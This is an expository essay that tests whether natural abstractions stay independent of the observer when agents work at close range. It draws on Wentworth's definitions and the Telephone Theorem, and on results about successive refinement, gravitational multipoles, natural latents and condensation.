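# Nested natural abstractions: does the reply to close-range agency keep abstractions independent of the observer?

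## The argument from distance, the objection and the nested reply

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why different minds divide up the world in similar ways. A tree's molecules could be grouped in endless ways, yet people have little trouble agreeing on what a tree is. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), divided the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech. The third is that a wide variety of minds, human or not, learn and use roughly the same ones. A *natural abstraction* is such a summary, which many different minds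 will probably use because of how the world is structured.

The idea depends on the words "far away", which raises an objection. Many creatures and machines work at close range, where the detail that distance would erase is still present and matters. If they need that detail, perhaps they determine the choice of summary rather than the world. One answer, the *nested reply*, is that close-range detail is itself a summary, which the world fixes just as firmly but for a smaller region. Judging this reply requires some technical setup.

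### Keeping what matters far away

Wentworth's 2020 essay *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* opens with someone who types "4+3" into a computer and thinks about adding two numbers, while inside the machine voltages rise and fall across small patches of metal and silicon. The exact voltages in the part of the chip that does arithmetic have no bearing on anything more than a few microns away, except through the numbers that go in and come out. Similarly, an astronomer predicting the path of the Sun treats every other star as a point with a mass and a position, because at such distances the arrangement of matter inside the star makes no practical difference.

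*Information* has its statistical sense here: one variable carries information about another if learning the first changes the probabilities of the second. A *summary* is a function of a system's detailed state that keeps what is relevant to some target and drops the rest. Statisticians call it a sufficient statistic. To say which targets count, Wentworth gives each variable a *neighbourhood*, the set of variables that count as near it. Everything outside the neighbourhood is far, and the summary has to serve all of it. Write X for the detailed state of the system, f(X) for the summary, and Y for any collection of variables outside the neighbourhood. The condition is then

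P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Someone who knows only the summary assigns the same probabilities to everything far away as someone who knows the complete state. Many functions meet this condition, including the trivial one that discards nothing, so the interesting summary is the smallest one that meets it. Real cases rarely meet the condition exactly. A summary's *tolerance* is the error in prediction or control that it is allowed to leave.

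Wentworth averages over the variables inside the neighbourhood, so they do not appear in the condition. When he asks how one voltage bears on the answer on the screen, he lets the nearby wires take all their likely values. Because of this averaging, the choice of neighbourhood can change what a summary must keep, even when the system behaves identically. In a toy case, two fair coins, A and B, are tossed, and a distant lamp lights up only if they match. If B is in A's neighbourhood, averaging over B leaves A with no information about the lamp, which lights half the time whichever way A falls, so the smallest summary of A is empty. If B is outside the neighbourhood, the summary has to keep A in full, because anyone who can see B and also knows A can predict the lamp perfectly.

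Wentworth wrote that the choice of neighbourhood "may vary by application". It could be a region of space, a stretch of time, or a set of variables in a diagram of causes and effects. His essay also has a version of the definition for planning, in which the summary must be enough to work out what would happen if someone intervened, as well as what an onlooker would see. For example, a driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan which streets to take in Los Angeles without settling which to take in San Francisco, provided the highway and the rough arrival time stay the same.

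A *boundary*, or Markov blanket, is a set of variables through which all influence between inside and outside has to pass. By definition, if you know the state of the boundary, learning about the inside gives you no further information about the outside. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth explained "far away" by nesting such boundaries like spheres around a point, though he added that they need not be spheres or even surfaces in space.

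### The argument from distance

With those terms the argument for natural abstractions runs as follows.

1. Physical influence is local. A thing acts directly only on what is next to it in space and time, so its influence on anything distant has to cross every boundary in between.
2. The crossings lose information. Variables that nobody tracks add noise, and chaos magnifies small uncertainties until they swamp the detail.
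3. What reaches distant places is therefore whatever crosses boundary after boundary almost unchanged, and in the physical world this is usually a small part of the full state.
4. Agents, meaning things that sense their surroundings and act so as to bring about some outcomes, mostly need to predict or steer things at a distance from the systems they deal with.
5. Agents have limited memory and computing power, so they do better to keep what serves those predictions and drop the rest.
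6. Many different agents will therefore keep the same summary of a given system, and the physics of the system determines which one.

Detail can be lost very fast. Wentworth told AXRP that each collision on a frictionless billiard table roughly doubles the uncertainty in a ball's direction. Thirty doublings multiply an error about a billionfold. Under his Telephone Theorem, named after the children's whispering game, the only information that stays relevant along an endless chain of nested boundaries is information that the later boundaries pass on almost perfectly.

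The theorem doesn't establish how small the surviving part is, though. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separated the theorems from the broader claims. They pointed out in an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, that the Telephone Theorem holds even for chains in which no information ever disappears. The smallness of summaries is therefore an observation about our universe, not a consequence of the theorem. Wentworth treats it that way in slides for a talk, where he writes that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". The observation is fair, but it still relies on someone to pick the chunks.

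Low-level detail can also sometimes matter at a distance. A commenter on the 2020 essay brought up row hammer, an attack in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that the charge in neighbouring rows changes and stored bits flip. Those charges are normally irrelevant to anyone at the keyboard, but an attacker makes them relevant on purpose. The commenter did not know how to fit such cases into the essay's account. They show that the claim that noise erases detail is about typical conditions.

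To extend the argument from physics to minds, Chan, Lang and Jenner use the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movements of single hairs on the cat have no effect the mouse could predict by the time their influence reaches it, but the cat's position and direction do. So the mouse tracks position and direction, as would almost any other creature with a stake in where the cat goes, although a flea on the cat has more use for the hairs.

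Premises 1 to 3 do not refer to an observer. This makes the argument attractive, because it could explain shared concepts without starting from shared brains or shared culture. "Abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world," Wentworth said on AXRP. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked which agents the hypothesis covers, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not address that question yet. Agents first appear in premise 4, which is the premise the objection challenges.

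### Agents that work close up

In *Optimization at a Distance* (2022, posted as johnswentworth), Wentworth came close to making premise 4 true by definition. He wanted an account of agents that excludes rocks. If we draw a boundary around a rock and call everything that crosses it an action, the rock perfectly achieves the goal of doing whatever it does. He therefore proposed looking only at agents that steer something far from themselves, where "far" means separated by many layers of cause and effect. Someone planning a party qualifies, since the party is days away from the phone calls that arrange it. If actions are only what still makes a difference at a distance, the proposal also excludes the constant collisions of air molecules with a person's skin and hair, which nobody wants to count as things the person does.

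A reader called aysja doubted that agents always work this way. Bacteria follow chemical gradients, which looks like agency, but the chemicals are "immediately present both temporally and spatially". Aysja granted that the cell is, in a sense, heading for a distant point where the concentration is highest, but said that its action at each moment is very close to the food it gains. Another reader, Martín Soto, raised the more abstract case of an agent that cares only about variables that happen to be very near it.

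Wentworth answered both. He replied to aysja that most agent-like things that last over time, including bacteria and humans, are steering their own future state, and that this future is far away from the present decision. The reply has some merit, since a cell that swims toward food now affects how well fed it is later, and a good deal of physics happens in between. But distance then depends on how far ahead an agent's outcomes lie, which differs enormously between a bacterium and a person saving for retirement, so no single "far away" works for all agents. The reply also addresses only where the goal is, not how the agent reaches it. However far ahead its goal lies, the cell gets there by responding to molecules at its own surface, and a summary of the water that is good enough for someone across the room would omit those molecules.

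Wentworth had to make a similar qualification in a later exchange with Soto, which appears in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. He said that pressure, temperature and volume summarise the earlier state of a gas for predicting a later one, as long as the two are "not too close together in time". An agent predicting over a shorter interval needs a different summary.

Wentworth answered Soto's own question about nearby variables more bluntly. If an agent has no concern with distant things, even as means to its ends, then "I probably just don't care about that agent", he wrote, since it will stay in its corner of the universe. He said much the same on AXRP about something that only optimizes the inside of a one-centimetre cube. This is reasonable advice on where to spend research time, but it weakens the defence of the hypothesis, because it accepts that the agent can have different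 summaries and then excludes it from the minds that have to agree. The exclusion rests on what matters to Wentworth or to people in general, so human interests now play a part in an argument that was supposed to do without observers.

These answers still fail to cover many close-range agents. A watchmaker repairing a watch for a customer overseas, for example, does work that has distant effects and a future purpose, so she is the kind of agent that Wentworth does care about. The customer needs to know only whether the watch keeps time, so no summary suited to the customer includes the bent tooth on one wheel that the watchmaker needs to know about.

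Chan, Lang and Jenner raised a related difficulty with the mathematics. They noted that the theorems concern infinite distance, whereas most abstractions people care about apply at finite distances. The speed of a rotating gear matters to a person standing a few feet away, but it is irrelevant in another galaxy, and even more so by the heat death of the universe. A strict reading of "what survives at a distance" would therefore exclude gears from the natural abstractions.

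### The nested reply

The watchmaker may need the tooth, but she does not need the vibrations of the atoms in the tooth. Her close-range knowledge is already a drastic summary, with a smaller "far away" than the customer's. The nested reply generalises this. It pieces together remarks from across this literature, of which the most important is the freedom in the 2020 definition to choose the neighbourhood. In premises:

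1. A summary is always a summary relative to some neighbourhood, and nothing in the definition sets the size of that neighbourhood.
2. If the neighbourhood shrinks, some variables that used to count as near now count as far, and the summary has to keep whatever is relevant to them.
3. Locality, noise and chaos operate inside the old neighbourhood as well as outside it, so most of the still finer detail disappears before it reaches the new, smaller boundary.
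4. The detail that a close-range agent needs is therefore a natural abstraction too, relative to the smaller neighbourhood.
5. Whatever an agent learns about a system, and whatever it does to the system, passes through the boundary where the two meet.
6. Any other agent that meets the system at the same boundary, with the same tolerance, will find the same summary there. Working at close range changes which summary an agent uses, and the world still fixes what that summary contains.

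The computer fits this pattern well. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe it in layers. The chip contains too many moving electrons for anyone to follow, but voltages at certain points predict nearly everything the electrons do that matters at a larger scale, and an idealised logic circuit does the same for the voltages. An engineer probing the chip is a close-range agent compared with someone at the keyboard. She needs the voltages, and so would any other engineer probing the same spot. On AXRP, Wentworth gave the mechanical example of a gear in a gearbox, whose rotation speed is information that stays local to the gear. Filan said that this information would not reach a person outside the box, and Wentworth agreed.

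Premise 3 is the most worrying, because noise needs enough distance to remove detail. If the smaller boundary is so close to the system that almost nothing has faded yet, the "summary" at that boundary is nearly the whole detailed state, and we learn very little by calling it a natural abstraction. The reply needs a *scale gap*, a range of sizes or times in which little happens, so that fast or small processes settle before slow or large ones change. Engineers have deliberately built such gaps between electrons and logic gates, but it is unclear whether nature supplies them in general. Chan, Lang and Jenner leave open whether levels of abstraction are clearly separable or pass smoothly into one another.

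The nested reply must also be consistent with Wentworth's claim that one can move an agent's boundary "quite a bit" without changing the summary that survives at a distance. He used this claim to explain how a driver can harmlessly think of the car as part of herself. The nested reply requires the summary to change when the boundary moves in far enough. The two claims fit together if the summary stays the same across each gap and changes between gaps. They fit badly if the summary keeps changing as the boundary moves in, because agents at slightly different distances would then have slightly different summaries, and only agents in nearly the same position could hope to share a stock of concepts.

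Distance alone does not identify a boundary. Filan asked Wentworth about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that boundaries following one beam give a different abstraction from those following the other, even at equal distances from the house. So "the same boundary" in premise 6 has to mean the same place, and often the same direction and time interval.

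### Mind, goals and scale

People who say that abstractions depend on the observer may mean that a summary depends on the mind that uses it, the goals it serves, or the scale at which it applies.

"The mind" can mean its sensors and computing power. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two identical systems looking at the same world, one through a colour camera and the other in black and white. The colour system might form the concept "blue", but the black-and-white system would not. Wentworth agreed when Soto concluded that observers with different senses may end up with different summaries. But he replied to the essay that capable agents outgrow their senses, as humans did when infrared and radio waves, which they cannot see, became useful abstractions for them as their abilities grew. This is a prediction about capable agents that could turn out to be right, but it does not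 follow from the definition of a summary.

The same essay illustrates the effect of goals with a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while the other scores for a white rim and a black centre. The players have the same view and the same memory limits, but the essay's author expects the first to think in halves and the second in rims. Wentworth had addressed this kind of case in 2021, in comments on his own project. He argued that a mind's values influence which abstractions it picks up, but only from a discrete set that the environment supplies. The pixel game does little to challenge that view, because nothing in it is far away and no noise erases anything. It does show that when physics leaves all the detail intact, an agent short of memory will choose what to drop based on its goals.

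The nested reply allows summaries to depend on scale. Call a summary *scale-relative* if it is fixed once someone gives a distance, duration or resolution, no matter who gives it, and *observer-relative* if it depends on the sensors, goals or computing power of a particular mind. A car's speed, similarly, has no value until someone names a frame of reference, but everyone who names the road gets the same number. The nested reply succeeds as a defence of observer-independence if summaries depend on scale in the same way. But something has to select the scale, and in practice an agent's size, reach and aims usually do so.

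## How summaries for near and far boundaries are related

An agent's size and aims may select the scale at which it works, but the nested reply also needs the summaries at different scales to fit together. If a watchmaker's summary of a watch were unrelated to her customer's, it would not be enough to show that both were natural. Exact summaries do fit together when one boundary encloses the other, and the proof is one line of probability. Approximate summaries, which people mostly use in practice, fit together less reliably.

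### From the near summary to the far one

Let X be the detailed state of a system, B1 the state of a boundary close around it, and B2 the state of a larger boundary that encloses B1. Because B1 is a boundary, someone who knows its state learns nothing more about B2 by looking at X. The usual notation is X → B1 → B2, and a sequence with this property is a *Markov chain*. To find the probability of some state of B2, we can go through every state b1 that the near boundary might be in and add up the results:

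P(B2 | X) = Σ P(B2 | b1) P(b1 | X), summed over b1.

On the right-hand side, X appears only in P(b1 | X), the probabilities it gives for the near boundary. Those probabilities are the smallest exact summary of X for that boundary, because an observer there can't distinguish two detailed states that give the same probabilities. In the same way, P(B2 | X) is the smallest exact summary for the far boundary. The equation therefore computes the far summary from the near one alone.

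Suppose someone rolls a die in a closed room. A lamp in the room turns red for a 1 or 2, green for a 3 or 4, and blue for a 5 or 6, and a bell next door rings unless the lamp is blue. Someone who sees only the lamp can sort the six faces into three groups. Someone next door who hears only the bell can sort them into two, because the red and green groups have merged. Moving outward can merge groups but never split one. For the same reason, a watchmaker who knows about the bent tooth can work out whether the watch will keep time, but her customer can't work out which tooth is bent from how well the watch keeps time.

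Wentworth's 2020 definition leads to the same conclusion, since shrinking the neighbourhood only adds variables to the target. Summing the probabilities for the larger set of variables over the added ones gives the probabilities for the smaller set.

The equation does not imply that the far summary is smaller than the near one. If the bell had a different tone for each colour of the lamp, the person next door would need all three groups. The equation also doesn't account for the difficulty of computing the far summary. A boundary made of 300 on-off switches has 2^300 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could carry out the sum term by term. Chan, Lang and Jenner make a similar criticism of how this literature uses information theory. A function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse can preserve all the information in its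 input, yet its output doesn't help someone recover that input. A close-range agent therefore has the far summary in principle but may still have to learn it separately.

When neither boundary encloses the other, as with Filan's house with two antennas, neither summary need determine the other. Suppose three independent, fair coin flips, a, b and c, determine what a house displays. A person in the street can see a and b through the front window, and a person in the garden can see b and c through the back. Each window is the boundary between the house and one of these people. The summary for the street is (a, b) and the summary for the garden is (b, c). Neither determines the other, since knowing a and b leaves c at even odds. This is true even if the two people have equally good eyesight and stand equally far away. The only flip they are sure to share is b. The summary for a boundary drawn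 further in, around the room where the coins landed, would need all three flips, so it would determine both of the others.

### What survives a long chain

The Telephone Theorem describes what happens when the chain of boundaries goes on forever. Call the original message M0 and the states of the successive boundaries M1, M2 and so on. We measure how much information each state contains about M0 in bits, where one bit is what you learn from seeing the result of a fair coin flip. This amount never grows along the chain and never falls below zero, so it must approach a limit, and far enough along, each further step loses almost no information about M0.

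Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* shows that, for variables with finitely many values, if a step loses no information about M0, then some function of the earlier message always equals some function of the later one. Their shared value contains everything that either message reveals about M0. Wentworth calls such a guaranteed match a deterministic constraint. For example, if the players in a whispering game garble every word but always keep the number of words the same, the number of words is a constraint of this kind.

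The match only has to become perfect in the limit, and it need not hold for any single part of the system. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two copies of a piece of string, each with a small random error in its length, and throws the original away. They then do the same with each copy, and so on. The error in any one string accumulates, but the number of strings doubles each round, so their average length remains a good estimate of the original length, with a typical error never larger than that of a single cut.

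In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Lang pointed out that the theorem runs in the opposite direction from the one an agent usually needs. The theorem fixes M0 and summarises more and more distant messages to guess M0, while an agent usually starts with something nearby and wants to know which details to keep for predicting many distant things. Lang did not see how the mathematics lets the agent drop any detail about nearby things, but acknowledged that this might be a misunderstanding. The nesting equation does run in the direction agents need, but it only shows that the far summary contains nothing beyond what is in the near one. Whether the far summary contains less depends on the system.

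The exact summary may not shrink at all as the boundary moves farther away. Suppose a single bit passes along a chain, and each step flips it with probability 0.1. After one step the bit carries 0.53 bits of information about its original value, after five steps 0.08, and after twenty about 0.0001. The information approaches zero as the chain grows. But after any finite number of steps, a final 1 is still slightly more likely if the original bit was 1 than if it was 0, so the exact summary has to include the whole original bit.

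Allowing some error removes this oddity. Someone who ignores the original bit will put the chance of a final 1 at 50%, which is wrong by 0.8^n/2 after n steps. She can forget the original bit from the eleventh step onwards if she accepts an error of five percentage points, but only from the eighteenth if she accepts an error of one point.

The finite-distance objection that Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrated with a gear is therefore partly about tolerance. Wentworth accepted the objection, replying that finite approximations were clearly the right approach and had been a major focus of his recent work. He defended the informality of his earlier results by saying that he had not yet known how to handle such approximations. A reader of the Telephone essay had similarly suggested that it might be better to ask how far each piece of information travels, in orders of magnitude, than whether it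 reaches infinity. The nesting equation suits this approach because it holds between any two enclosing boundaries, however close, but it applies to exact summaries and can fail when a tolerance is allowed.

### Approximate summaries do not always nest

The best summary of a given size does not always determine the best smaller one. Suppose a point is equally likely to be anywhere along a metre rule, and we want to estimate its position from a label with the smallest average squared error. With two labels, it is best to divide the rule into halves, and with three, into thirds. The middle third contains the halfway mark, so someone who knows only that the point is in the middle third cannot tell which half it is in.

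Information theorists call this the problem of *successive refinement*. In *Successive Refinement of Information*, Equitz and Cover (1991) asked when someone can describe data roughly and then add detail in stages, so that the description at every stage is the best possible for its length. They proved that this works exactly when the best descriptions of different lengths can form a Markov chain, meaning that one can produce the coarse description from the fine one without going back to the data. They showed that the condition holds for Gaussian (bell-curve) data with squared error, and for data from a finite alphabet when the error is the share of wrong symbols. They also found a simple symmetric distribution for which it fails with absolute error.

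Those results concern reproducing the data, whereas a summary here only has to preserve information about a target. In *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023) limit how many bits a summary may carry about the system X and look for the summary that carries the most information about a target Y. They then raise the limit and ask whether the new best summary can keep everything in the old one. They compare this informally to school, where advanced students sometimes have to unlearn a simplified account that was the best one for beginners.

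Charvin and colleagues proved that no unlearning is necessary when X and Y are jointly Gaussian, when each has only two possible values, or when X determines Y. For other cases they devised a geometric test. Each value of a summary gives a set of probabilities for X, which can be plotted as a point, and the points for all the values span a shape. If the best summaries nest, some versions of them have the coarse summary's shape inside the fine summary's. In small numerical examples the nesting was sometimes imperfect, but the loss was typically one or two orders of magnitude smaller than the information involved. This is encouraging for the nested reply, though the examples were very simple and the target never changed.

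Near and far boundaries are different targets. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz, 2017) allows the target to change from one stage of processing to the next, where each stage receives only what the previous stage passed on. If X is a fair bit and each target is a noisy copy of it, the best summaries nest, provided that the later stages need no more information than the earlier ones. The same is true for single Gaussian variables. But the paper also gives a case, much like the house with two windows, where the best summaries don't nest. X has two independent parts, the target at the first stage is one part, and the target at the second stage is the other. The best summary for the first stage contains no information about the second target, so the second stage receives none.

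Even when one boundary encloses the other, a limit on memory can make their summaries unrelated. Suppose the near boundary displays one fair bit, a, perfectly and another, b, with a one-in-ten chance of error, while the far boundary receives only the noisy copy of b. The exact summaries are (a, b) and b, which nest as they should. Now let each agent remember just one bit. The near agent does best to remember a, which gives her a full bit of information about her boundary, while b would give her only 0.53. The far agent has no use for a and remembers b. Each agent has made the best choice, but their summaries have nothing in common.

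This is a problem for the argument from distance, because its fifth premise relies on limited memory to push agents towards the same summary. Limited memory may do that when agents share a boundary, but it can push agents at different boundaries towards different summaries.

An agent's tolerance can also differ from one quantity to another. One agent might need to know a thing's position precisely and its speed only roughly, while another needs the opposite. *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria*, by Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues, sets a separate tolerance for each component of the data and shows that nesting can then fail even for pairs of Gaussian variables, although it never fails for a single Gaussian variable with squared error. So "the same tolerance" in the nested reply has to mean the same tolerance for every quantity that matters.

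### The gravity of a lump

Approximate summaries nest very well for gravity. Suppose an irregular rock of mass M fits inside a sphere of radius a. Its gravitational potential, whose slope gives the pull on a nearby object, is a sum of terms called *multipoles*. The order-0 term depends only on the total mass and falls off with distance r as 1/r. The order-1 term depends on where the centre of mass is and falls off as 1/r². The order-2 term depends on how stretched or flattened the rock is and falls off as 1/r³. Higher-order terms describe finer features and fall off even faster.

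Each order l takes 2l + 1 numbers, so keeping every order up to p takes (p + 1)² numbers. The error from dropping the rest, as a fraction of the basic potential GM/r (where G is the gravitational constant), is at most

(a/r)^(p+1) / (1 − a/r).

For a tolerance of 0.2%, the formula gives the following.

| Distance from the centre | Highest order kept | Numbers in the summary | Largest possible error |
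|---|---|---|---|
| 100a | 1 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10a | 2 | 9 | 0.11% |
| 2a | 9 | 100 | 0.20% |
| 1.1a | 90 | 8,281 | 0.19% |

The four numbers at 100a give the rock's mass and the position of its centre of mass, which is how Wentworth's astronomer treats a distant star. The nine numbers at 10a include those four, and the hundred at 2a include the nine. Someone close to the rock can therefore get a distant observer's summary by dropping the extra numbers. These counts are for the worst case, since a perfectly round ball needs only its mass and position at any distance outside it.

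As with the noisy bit, the exact summary does not shrink with distance. The complete potential on any sphere around the rock determines every multipole, and these determine the potential on every other such sphere, so the same infinite list is relevant at 2a and at 100a. The counts in the table differ only because of the tolerance, and they depend on its size as well as on distance. With a tolerance of 2%, they would be 1, 4 and 49 at 100a, 10a and 2a.

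Observers who measure from different origins write down different numbers for the same rock, but moving the origin mixes each order only with lower ones. The new numbers of order 2, for instance, depend only on the old numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2. Two people who have both kept everything up to order p can therefore translate between their summaries exactly, without measuring the rock again. A badly placed origin may require more orders for the same tolerance, because the sphere around it has to be larger to contain the rock. But the summary up to a given order contains the same information whichever origin is chosen, which is the sort of agreement we should expect if the nested reply is right.

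Astronomers and physicists use this nesting to reduce computation. A direct simulation of a million stars has to calculate the forces between about 500 billion pairs at every time step. The fast multipole method, which Leslie Greengard and Vladimir Rokhlin published in 1987, divides space into boxes within boxes. The program computes the multipoles of the smallest boxes from the stars in them. For each larger box, it shifts the multipoles of the boxes inside to a common centre and adds them, without using the stars again. It then calculates the forces between distant boxes from their multipoles alone, and the total work grows roughly in proportion to the number of stars.

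For boxes that touch, a/r is too close to 1 and the series converges slowly or not at all, so the program computes the forces between the nearest pairs directly, star by star. This lends some support to the worry that a boundary can be too close for any useful summary, because at the shortest range, using the full list of stars takes less computation than an expansion accurate enough to replace it.

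### When two minds must agree

Two agents may explain what they see with different hidden variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which they can still translate between these variables. In the paper, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each has a hidden variable, or *latent*, that accounts for the whole connection between the parts, so that the parts are independent of each other once the latent is known.

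Alice's latent is a *natural latent* if one can also work out its value from either part alone. For example, the bias of a die is approximately a natural latent. Given the bias, the first 500 rolls give no further information about the next 500, and either batch is enough to estimate the bias well. By the theorem, a natural latent of Alice's must be a function of Bob's latent, whichever latent Bob uses. This is because anything one can work out from either part is information the parts share, and Bob's latent must contain all the information they share.

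The converse also holds. Bob could use either part as his latent, since each trivially accounts for the connection between the two. To be sure of translating in both cases, Alice needs a latent she can compute from either part, which makes it natural. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version of the theorem that allows for errors. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who saw only the second batch would have an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the first. The theorem guarantees that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits. The guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows, so they recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts.

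Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires the parts to share a deterministic constraint, like those in the Telephone Theorem, and to be independent given its value. A bit and a noisy copy of it have no exact natural latent, because they are related but nothing about them is certain to match. One of the more promising cases is a process whose fast and slow changes happen on widely separated timescales.

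A natural latent is also narrower than a summary. In the house with two windows, the natural latent for the two views is b, since both people can see it and nothing else connects what they see. The person in the street still needs a. To count a as natural, one would have to find smaller parts of the front room that each reveal it. For example, one can estimate a gear's rotation speed from the motion of any small patch of the metal.

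One consequence of the theorem helps the nested reply. Suppose a large collection of parts has one natural latent (the wide one), and two or three of those parts have another (the narrow one). Any part reveals the wide latent, so the two or three parts share it. The narrow latent accounts for everything they share, so it determines the wide one. For example, houses across a town share only the town, but houses on one street also share the street, and knowing the street is enough to know the town.

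### Who divides the world into parts?

All of this assumes that the agents "can agree (or converge)" on a way to break their observations into parts, a premise Wentworth and Lorell describe as crucial. If we divide the house's display into two parts, one containing a and the other containing b and c, the parts have nothing in common and the natural latent is empty.

Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised this problem in their review, with an example of two particles that are always either both to the right of some point or both to the left. If the variables are the two positions, the side can be worked out from either one, so it is shared information. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, which together contain the same information as the two positions. The side can then be worked out from the centre of mass but not from the separation,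 so it is no longer shared.

Wentworth replied that physical locality gives "a very strong preferred way" to divide things up. He argued that it would make no sense to mix the states of five distant patches of space and call the mixture a variable, and that nothing in an agent's experience would suggest doing so. People might still describe what happens inside each patch differently, but this would not change what the patches have in common.

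One reviewer was not convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable, even though it involves all of them at once. Many small local changes of description can also add up to a non-local one.

Wentworth's answer is persuasive against arbitrary mixtures, since agents do interact with the world one local patch at a time. As the multipoles show, the centre of mass is more naturally a summary of the particles than an alternative way to list them. But locality does not determine how large a patch should be, and different sizes can lead to different shared information, so two agents who both use local patches still have to agree on their size.

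### Concepts attached to sets of variables

Condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, allows for many scales from the start. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with questions, often several at once, and a clerk looks up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. For example, it makes sense to put differential equations in their own notebook, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that the clerk doesn't fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both.

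In the mathematical version, the questions are variables, the notebooks are latents, and the amount of text is the number of bits. So each concept is attached to a particular set of variables. Concepts range from very general ones, which help with all the variables, to leftover details that concern only one.

Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, give an example with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of roughly the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. Putting everything into a single code is wasteful, because describing even one point requires the whole code. It is much better to have one latent for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group, and one for the common shape, with each latent attached only to the points it affects. The result is slightly imperfect because a few points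 determine the centre of their cluster only approximately.

A condensation is perfect if answering any set of questions never requires more information than the answers themselves contain. Suppose two people both have perfect condensations of the same variables. For any set of those variables, take one person's latent for that set together with all the broader latents above it. This bundle determines the other person's bundle for the same set, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is the special case with a single shared latent at the top. In the general case, the guarantee covers only whole bundles, so two people may divide a bundle differently between the narrow concept and the broader ones above it. This still fits the nested reply well, because in that reply a near summary already contains the far ones.

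Demski acknowledges that the theory has serious limits. Some collections of variables have no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation. The theory does not account for how much computation is needed, and the rule that the clerk must fetch every tagged notebook is rather artificial. It also still requires agreement on variables. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, notes that condensation, like the theory of natural latents, starts from agreement on a few things, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and is meant to derive agreement on abstract concepts from them.

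Eisenstat calls the starting variables "given" rather than "observable" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Demski prefers to treat them as questions that interest someone, in which case the choice of variables would already depend on an observer's interests. Demski also reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. But Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation does pick out a correct set of latents when its conditions hold.

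How neatly two sets of concepts match depends on the gaps between scales. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a nearly perfect kind of condensation that tolerates small errors. Under this kind of condensation, two people's latents should match one to one if the sets of variables attached to different latents are sufficiently distinct. Otherwise, each of one person's latents is determined only by some small group of the other's.

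Eisenstat illustrates the difficulty with a tree and one of its branches. If the tree is much larger than the branch, an observer can work out the tree's overall shape without looking at the branch, and the two concepts stay separate. If they are similar in size, the observer needs to see the branch to work out the tree's shape, and information about one mixes with information about the other.

A random walk has no such gap. Suppose a walker steps left or right at random, and someone summarises the path by recording the position at a moment near the middle, then at a moment within each half, and so on down to single steps. Someone else does the same but chooses different moments. Both schemes are sound because, given any recorded position, the path before it is independent of the path after it. Since the moments differ, each entry in one record can only be estimated, though fairly confidently,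 from a few entries in the other. The two people can translate between their records, but one concept for the first person corresponds to several for the second. Eisenstat leaves open whether a better match is possible.

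## A flower, its petals and its cells

The nesting results start from a system that someone has already separated from its surroundings and don't explain where the separation comes from. Wentworth explored this question in *Pointing to a Flower* (2020) by asking how a program could track one flower in a simulation of every molecule in a garden.

A user draws a boundary around the flower. From then on, the program must list the particles in the flower at any moment, or draw the flower without its background, on request. The obvious methods fail. A list of the original molecules goes out of date because a flower replaces most of its molecules over time. A fixed region of space fails if the flower moves, and matching its appearance fails if it wilts or if a similar flower grows beside it. Tracking a dense region works in air, but fails if someone submerges the flower in water.

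### The rule

Wentworth's proposal relies on the size of summaries. Step by step, it works like this:

1. Choose a candidate boundary in space and time. It encloses some region at every moment, and at the first moment it has to match the user's drawing.
2. Call everything inside it X. Leave a zone around X for nearby, noisy variables, and call everything beyond the zone Y.
3. Find the smallest summary of X for predicting Y, and measure its size.
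4. Shift the boundary slightly and measure again. If every small shift makes the summary larger, the boundary is *locally minimal* and belongs to an object.

If the user did not draw the boundary, two useless boundaries would do best: one around nothing, which has no details to summarise, and one around the whole garden for all time, which leaves nothing outside to predict.

To see why the boundary should follow the flower, suppose that the flower's outward features, such as its shape and colour, amount to 20 bits, and the arrangement of its cells and veins to another 1,000. (Realistic numbers would be vastly larger.) If the boundary moves with the flower, noise in the surrounding air wipes out information about the internal arrangement before it can reach anything distant, so a 20-bit summary is enough. If the boundary stays put while the flower moves away, the flower itself becomes part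 of the distant variables. Its cells keep roughly the same arrangement, so their starting arrangement is highly informative about those variables, and the summary has to include all 1,020 bits. If the boundary followed all of the flower except one petal, which contained a twentieth of the internal detail, the summary would still need 70 bits.

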